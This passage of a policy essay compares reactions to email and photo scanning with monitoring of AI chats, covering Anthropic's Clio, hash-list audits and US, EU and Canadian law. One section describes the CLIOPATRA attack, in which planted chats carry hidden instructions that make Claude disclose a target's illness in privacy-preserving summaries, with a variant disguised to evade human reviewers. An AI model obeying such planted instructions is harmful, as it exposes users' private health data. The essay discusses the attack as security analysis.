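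The operator can't offer this service for every picture, because offenders would send in theirs, so someone has to decide which pictures deserve an answer. Teague and Cohney identify a more serious limit, that the check works only for people who know what to look for. In 2017 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation published allegations of war crimes by Australian forces in Afghanistan, based on leaked documents and images, and in 2019 the police raided it to find the source. If the police had added those images to a list before anyone published them, no journalist would have known to ask about them.

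Proving that one exact hash is absent also doesn't rule out a hash close to it, which software such as PhotoDNA would count as a match.

Teague and Cohney also describe an attack that shows why one check is not enough. Someone makes a terrorist image with the same hash as the Tiananmen photo and makes sure the police find it. The authorities then add it to their list in good faith, and the scanner flags everyone who shares the photo. Certification would fail because the groups would be approving a real terrorist image. The second check would expose the problem because the operator could not prove that the photo's hash is not on the list.

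Other researchers have tried to prevent an operator from giving one person a special list. Thomas and colleagues use a Merkle tree, in which software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one short value remains. Every phone holds that value. A phone needs only about 24 more hashes to confirm that an entry belongs to a list the size of NCMEC's, which has 12.1 million hashes. Each entry also carries the signature of the organisation that supplied it, and an auditor can reconstruct everything that was ever on the list. Thomas and colleagues use exact cryptographic hashes to stop attackers from forging matches, so anyone who changes a single pixel of an image escapes detection.

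*PICS* (Goel, Miao and colleagues) makes the operator commit publicly to its list with a 32-byte value, so it can't secretly add items for particular users. In their tests, matching with the commitment took 1.2 to 2 times as long as matching without it and sent 1.6 to 2 times as much data. That overhead is modest, but the method only guarantees that the list stays the same. It doesn't restrict what the list contains.

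All these proposals came after Apple had given up its plan, so nobody knows whether they would have reduced the protest. They would probably have eased the fear of secret changes, but not the fear of an open change in the law. Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone can't fully settle whether to trust the list or the software that uses it.

### Clio, which reports only on groups

Lists are not much help with AI conversations, where nearly everything is new. Anthropic built Clio to find out what people use Claude for without having staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

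1. Claude reads each conversation in a sample and answers a set question, such as what the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. Software groups answers with similar meanings.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. Claude reads some answers from each remaining group and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
5. A model grades each description for privacy, and Clio removes any that fail.

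An analyst sees only the descriptions and the counts, such as the share of conversations about job applications. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy protections on 5,000 conversations, using a model that scored text from 1 (identifies one person) to 5 (identifies nobody). About 10% of the original conversations scored 1 or 2. After the first step that share fell to 1.5%, and no final description scored below 4. The scoring model had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, many of which the researchers had edited to include invented private details.

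The test found no failures, but it produced only about 50 descriptions if each group had about 100 conversations, as Anthropic assumed when it estimated the cost. Finding no failures among 50 descriptions is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Its *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR, had used the tool to study about 250,000 conversations each without seeing the conversations themselves. The *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London had two weeks, the published descriptions and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users. They failed to identify any, but they did link one group to a popular open-source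 project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

The Imperial team worked from finished results, while *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested a more active attacker, who knows a person's age, sex and one symptom and wants to learn their illness. The researchers ran a local copy of Clio on real public chats and added invented medical chats as targets. If the smallest group Clio reports has 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49 chats that mention the same age, sex and symptom. Clio may then group the target's chat with them, making the group large enough to report. The planted chats also contain hidden instructions for Claude to name the illness in its description.

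With Claude models and 1,000 other chats, the attacker could guess confidently about 17 of 100 targets, and every guess was correct. Someone guessing from the same facts without Clio would have been right about 24% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 65% comes from Alibaba's Qwen models, for which Anthropic had not written Clio's instructions. Larger samples exposed fewer targets. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the share fell from 26% with 1,000 chats to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. A stealthier version of the attack could get past a human reviewer by disguising the illness in a harmless-looking description about a paper on covid-19.

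Anthropic considers an attack using planted conversations possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, partly because it publishes a study's dates only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or a friend of one, might know the plans in advance. They are right that the Imperial audit did not test this possibility, but random sampling makes the attack much harder than it was in their experiment. If Anthropic draws 250,000 conversations from 250 million, the target's chat has one chance in 1,000 of being in the sample, however many chats the attacker plants. The attacker would also need to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample. With the 2% success rate, the attack has roughly one chance in 50,000 of working. The risk is higher for someone who has discussed an illness in hundreds of chats.

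These protections apply to research. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that employees get no access to raw conversations and that the tool never analyses a specific person's behaviour. But Anthropic also uses Clio to look for misuse, and Tamkin and colleagues write that these runs skip the minimum group size and the final privacy check. Authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts, and a few designated employees can then read the conversations. One run found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them.

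Research can also contribute to enforcement, because Anthropic gives its safety team descriptions of any misuse that a study finds. This is a mild form of function creep, since Anthropic shares only group-level data, but users who accept the research may not expect it.

Clio can help people whom other software has wrongly flagged. Anthropic used it to compare groups of conversations and found that its classifiers were flagging job applications, ordinary programming questions about security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Anthropic could correct these errors without having staff read a random selection of chats.

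There is little sign of public protest against Clio. Anthropic consulted civil society groups before publishing it and made changes in response, which may have helped. But research runs don't lead to account closures or police reports, so few users have a reason to complain about Clio or even know it exists. The privacy protections limit what Clio can detect. A lone user planning an attack would be in a group of one, which the research version discards, and Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the tool isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. For that, Anthropic still relies on classifiers that judge each conversation and on employees who read what the classifiers flag.

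## How far the earlier cases predict reactions to AI monitoring

People who expect a backlash against AI monitoring usually argue by analogy. Companies used software to scan private email and photos, had employees review what it flagged, and reported some of it to the police. People protested when they found out. AI companies now do much the same with conversations, so these people expect protests again. Those who expect no backlash also argue by analogy, but they compare AI monitoring to spam filters, which hardly anyone minds.

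Either argument works only if AI conversations share the features that made people object in the earlier cases. AI conversations differ from email in at least five ways that could change the reaction.

### What is different about AI conversations

Google was an outsider to the emails that Gmail's software read, whereas Anthropic's own software is one side of a conversation with Claude. This matters under California's wiretapping law because, as the law firm Jones Walker explains, a party to a conversation cannot eavesdrop on it. Some of the people who sued Google had no Gmail accounts, but few people are in a similar position with Claude, except when a user pastes in a friend's messages. A shop that puts another company's chatbot on its website is in a weaker legal position, since the chatbot's maker may count as an outsider.

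The company's product also writes half of the conversation and may contribute to the harm. After media reports in September 2026 suggested that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge attacker, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said Parliament would address AI safety that autumn (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). Few people would object to a company checking what its own product tells users, so this difference should lower objections to monitoring, but it may raise objections to police referrals. Companies build chatbots' interfaces to invite people to confide, according to the legal scholar Theodore Christakis (2026, *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, part 2). A company that encourages someone to talk and then reports them looks worse than an email provider that only carried a message.

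AI companies can usually read users' conversations already, so a new classifier gives them no new access. Apple's critics and Signal could defend a promise that nobody else would see a message, but most chatbots come with no such promise. This should lower objections, though probably not by much, since people objected to Gmail scanning even though Google could already read the emails. AI companies' access may also change. On 13 May 2026 Meta launched a WhatsApp mode that runs conversations with its AI inside hardware that Meta cannot see into. Christakis welcomes this but points out that a company that can't see a conversation can't step in to prevent harm. Putting a safety check inside the sealed hardware would restart the argument over Apple's scanner, and the people who had chosen the sealed mode would be the most likely to object.

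Monitoring of AI conversations judges meaning, whereas hash matching looks for known files. Christakis describes the conversations as unusually intimate and hard to interpret, and notes that the public knows almost nothing about companies' criteria, volumes or error rates. This should raise objections. Better models will make fewer mistakes with detective stories and dark jokes, but only because they understand more of what people write. That should reassure people who mainly fear false alarms, but not those who dislike having a company's software understand them.

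People also confide more in chatbots than in most emails. Perkins Coie, another law firm, summarised a panel on whether the Fourth Amendment protects AI chats. The Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant for records of where someone's phone has been. The panellists said chats are arguably more sensitive still, because they often contain people's innermost thoughts about illness, beliefs and relationships. However, a federal judge in New York let prosecutors read the conversations in which Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, had discussed possible fraud defences with Claude. According to TechSpot, the judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner's lawyers had not told him to consult it.

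This difference should increase objections more than any other, but some of those objections may not be about safety checks. According to the first part of Christakis's study, every major provider trains its models on consumer conversations by default. At two or more companies, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the user's opt-out from training for the whole conversation. Someone who says they dislike companies reading their chats may be objecting to the training.

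Finally, courts may hold an AI company liable for staying silent. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman under California law on 21 September 2026, alleging that the company flagged the attacker's account in June 2025 and chose not to tell the police. The case centres on a duty to warn, which no court has applied to an AI company, according to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026). California's courts have applied a related duty to therapists since 1976, when the state's Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens.

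The risk of such lawsuits should reduce public objections to monitoring, because identifiable victims would be arguing for more checks. It should also make companies less responsive to the objections that remain. Google could satisfy Gmail's critics by giving up some advertising, but an AI company that stopped looking for threats would have to defend that decision in court after the next attack.

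### What the law says about AI chats

The EU's exception for scanning messages probably does not cover a conversation between one person and a chatbot. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026), adopted in July, applies to "interpersonal communications services" such as internet calls, messaging and web-based email. Under EU telecoms law, such a service lets a limited number of people exchange information with one another, and a chatbot is not a person. No court seems to have ruled on this. A chat that several people share with a bot, or a bot inside a messaging app, would be harder to classify.

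If this reading is right, AI companies don't need the exception, because the confidentiality rules it suspends don't protect these conversations. They can keep checking chats even if the exception expires in April 2028, as long as they follow the EU's general data protection rules. But they don't have to follow the exception's safeguards, such as human confirmation of suspected grooming. The exception also requires that scanning software not understand what a conversation is about, a condition OpenAI's reasoning models could hardly meet. So a European has more specific protection against scanning when writing to a friend on Instagram than when typing the same words to ChatGPT.

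US lawyers disagree about when AI companies may give chats to the police. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers both prompts and responses, so the police need a warrant to get them. She notes that courts have treated what a browser sends to a website as a communication for more than 20 years, even though a computer is on the other end. Pfefferkorn also points out that a federal agent relied on the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, though she admits the agent may only have copied standard wording.

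If Pfefferkorn is right, the Act also restricts what a company may hand over unasked. It allows a company to disclose a message if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires it. That exception fits OpenAI's referrals for threats of violence much better than it fits Anthropic's clause about illegal activity in general. An AI company might still get round the restriction by claiming to be the intended recipient of everything users type, since the Act also lets the intended recipient of a message agree to its disclosure.

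The emergency rule permits a report but doesn't require one, and the federal duty to report CSAM doesn't extend to threats of violence. Some state politicians want tougher laws. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, Florida's attorney general, who has accused OpenAI of facilitating the shooting at Florida State University, wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring for companies whose chatbots are involved in crimes. His proposal targets what a chatbot does, so it might not cover a company that only failed to report a user. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that technology companies are trying to write state safety rules that exempt some of their main products.

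Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, four months after Tumbler Ridge. In the bill's text, published by the Parliament of Canada, the sections on chatbots contain no duty to report a threat to the police. They would require a large chatbot service to do three related things:

- If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people.
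- The company must publish its criteria for notifying the police of a threat to someone's life, "if any".
- It must publish how many times it notified the police and which forces it told. It must also describe the circumstances, but only to the regulator.

A company cannot interrupt such a conversation without detecting it, so the bill would make some monitoring compulsory. It would not require social media companies to search proactively for harmful content, according to Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026), a law firm's summary. EU lawmakers have spent six years arguing about private messages, and their exception probably leaves chatbots out. Canada's bill would cover chatbots but, as McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains, exclude private messaging features.

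The words "if any" would let a company have no criteria for notifying the police, but after Tumbler Ridge few companies would want to admit publicly that they have none. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* suggests that the public could use the published policies to work out what companies ought to report, and that the plans could help people bring class actions. Stricter rules could come later, since the bill lets regulations add measures for users who express an intention to kill, and the new regulator could issue guidance on when services should contact the police, according to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers.

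The main civil liberties objection is that Bill C-34 would push companies to monitor more conversations and report more users. *Bill C-34's AI provisions*, an Epoch Times opinion piece reposted by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian legal advocacy group, attributes this to unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. The argument is plausible, because the bill would penalise a company for missing a dangerous message but not for making an unnecessary report. Companies also would not have to publish how many of their reports were mistaken.

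The bill is not yet law. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) reports that a House of Commons committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. He quotes an opposition MP who cited the government's estimate that the regulator would need 12 to 18 months or more to start issuing rules. Even if the bill passes early in 2027, the first official counts of police notifications are unlikely before 2028.

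### Five predictions and the record so far

The earlier disputes suggest five predictions about AI monitoring.

| Prediction | Earlier case that suggests it | Result in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Late discovery provokes more than the practice itself | Yahoo's secret search | Failed |
| Police referral provokes more than blocking | Apple's photo check and its nudity warning | Held, until Tumbler Ridge |
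| Open-ended judgement provokes more than matching | Google's classifier and its hash matching | Cannot yet be judged |
| Organised customers win changes faster than individuals | Gmail's business customers | Held |
| A visible failure to act reverses the pressure | The lawsuits over Apple's withdrawal | Held |

OpenAI disclosed its police referrals in the middle of a long post in August 2025. People mostly attacked the referrals and said much less about how OpenAI had disclosed them, and OpenAI changed nothing. Anthropic announced its 30-day rule openly, but Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model almost at once. Concealment may still matter in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026).

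Anthropic banned millions of accounts without organised protest, but one passage about the police in OpenAI's post drew an outcry. That supports the prediction that referrals provoke more objection than blocking does. After the shooting, though, people complained that OpenAI had only banned the attacker. The prediction came from cases where critics spoke for users, and it left out the people a user might hurt.

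AI companies' reports based on hash matching have caused no visible protest, while their judgements about threats and age have. But the matching looks only for child abuse images, which hardly anyone defends, and the judgements about threats can lead to police involvement. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether people minded the use of judgement, what was being looked for, or the consequences. Anthropic's reports of new abuse material found by a classifier have also caused no protest, which counts slightly against the prediction. However, people seldom objected to Google's classifier until the two fathers' story appeared, and no comparable mistake by an AI company has become public.

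Anthropic's business customers waited no more than twelve weeks for the company to announce a replacement for the 30-day rule, while consumers are still waiting for the privilege and encryption that OpenAI's leaders promised them in 2025. Individuals have some influence. Pfefferkorn notes that downloads of Claude surged after Anthropic resisted the US Department of Defense over issues including mass surveillance of Americans. But those users were rewarding a stand the company had already taken, which is easier than getting a company to change its position. The fastest change came after the shooting. By April, OpenAI had published a broader test for calling the police.

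Tumbler Ridge fits the last prediction almost perfectly, since complaints shifted from reporting users to failing to report one. Besides the province's lawsuit, British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). The pressure was much stronger than the Apple case suggested it would be, since in that case Apple's opponents lost in court and Apple did not bring its scanner back.

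Three of the four predictions that can be judged held, but four coin tosses would do at least as well about 31% of the time. Anyone writing these predictions in December 2026 already knows about Tumbler Ridge and Anthropic's retreat, and few people in early 2025 would have included the fifth. The verdicts are also generous. People ended up angrier about a ban than about any referral, and if that counts as a failure of the second prediction, only two of the four held.

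A fairer test needs events that have not happened yet. If the earlier cases are a good guide, the first well-documented case of police hurting an innocent user after a referral should bring changes within months, as Google's treatment of the fathers did. If Canada's bill passes, the published counts of police notifications should cause more argument than the compulsory interruptions. And if an AI company starts using its classifiers to look for a less serious crime, such as drug use, it should face more opposition than it did for scanning for threats of violence.

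### As ordinary as spam filtering

People may well stop noticing most AI monitoring. Spam filters run all the time, and people seldom think about them. Most checks on AI conversations also end quietly, with a refusal or a changed answer, and some protect the user directly, for example by catching a thief who has taken over an account. Scanning for abuse images already goes almost unnoticed. When the EU exception lapsed in April 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap said they would continue their voluntary measures, according to apd.cat's *100% of providers lose legal protection to scan messages* (2026). They have faced no visible consequences for it. Laws such as Canada's would make some checks a routine requirement, and bereaved families will keep asking for more.

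The case against using spam filters to predict reactions to AI monitoring is that mistakes have different consequences. A spam filter puts wrongly flagged messages in a folder that the user can open. Mistakenly referring a user to the police can lead to an arrest, and the user may not learn the reason until the police arrive.

New uses of stored conversations could also prolong the dispute. US police have sought "reverse" warrants, which start from a place or a phrase and ask a company who was there or who typed it, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Pfefferkorn recounts that after Google began complying with geofence warrants, which ask for every phone near a certain place at a certain time, they grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. The police could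 similarly ask OpenAI for everyone who typed a particular question. OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the account, but Pfefferkorn thinks the company probably could produce such a list. People who had accepted a check for violent threats would then have to decide whether to accept this too.

Consumers may also gain an alternative to monitored AI services. Someone who disliked Gmail's scanning could move to Outlook, which also scanned mail, though not for ads. If sealed modes like Meta's spread, a company that can read its users' conversations will have to explain why it wants to read them, which email providers seldom had to do.

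The two cases predict reactions to different parts of the monitoring. Refusals, warnings and steered answers will probably become as ordinary as spam filtering, because they stay inside the conversation and a mistake does the user very little harm. Police referrals will probably remain contentious. At the rate of July to September 2026, OpenAI alone would make more than 800 referrals a year. If one in a hundred went badly wrong, about eight a year would, and some of the people affected would talk to a reporter or a lawyer.
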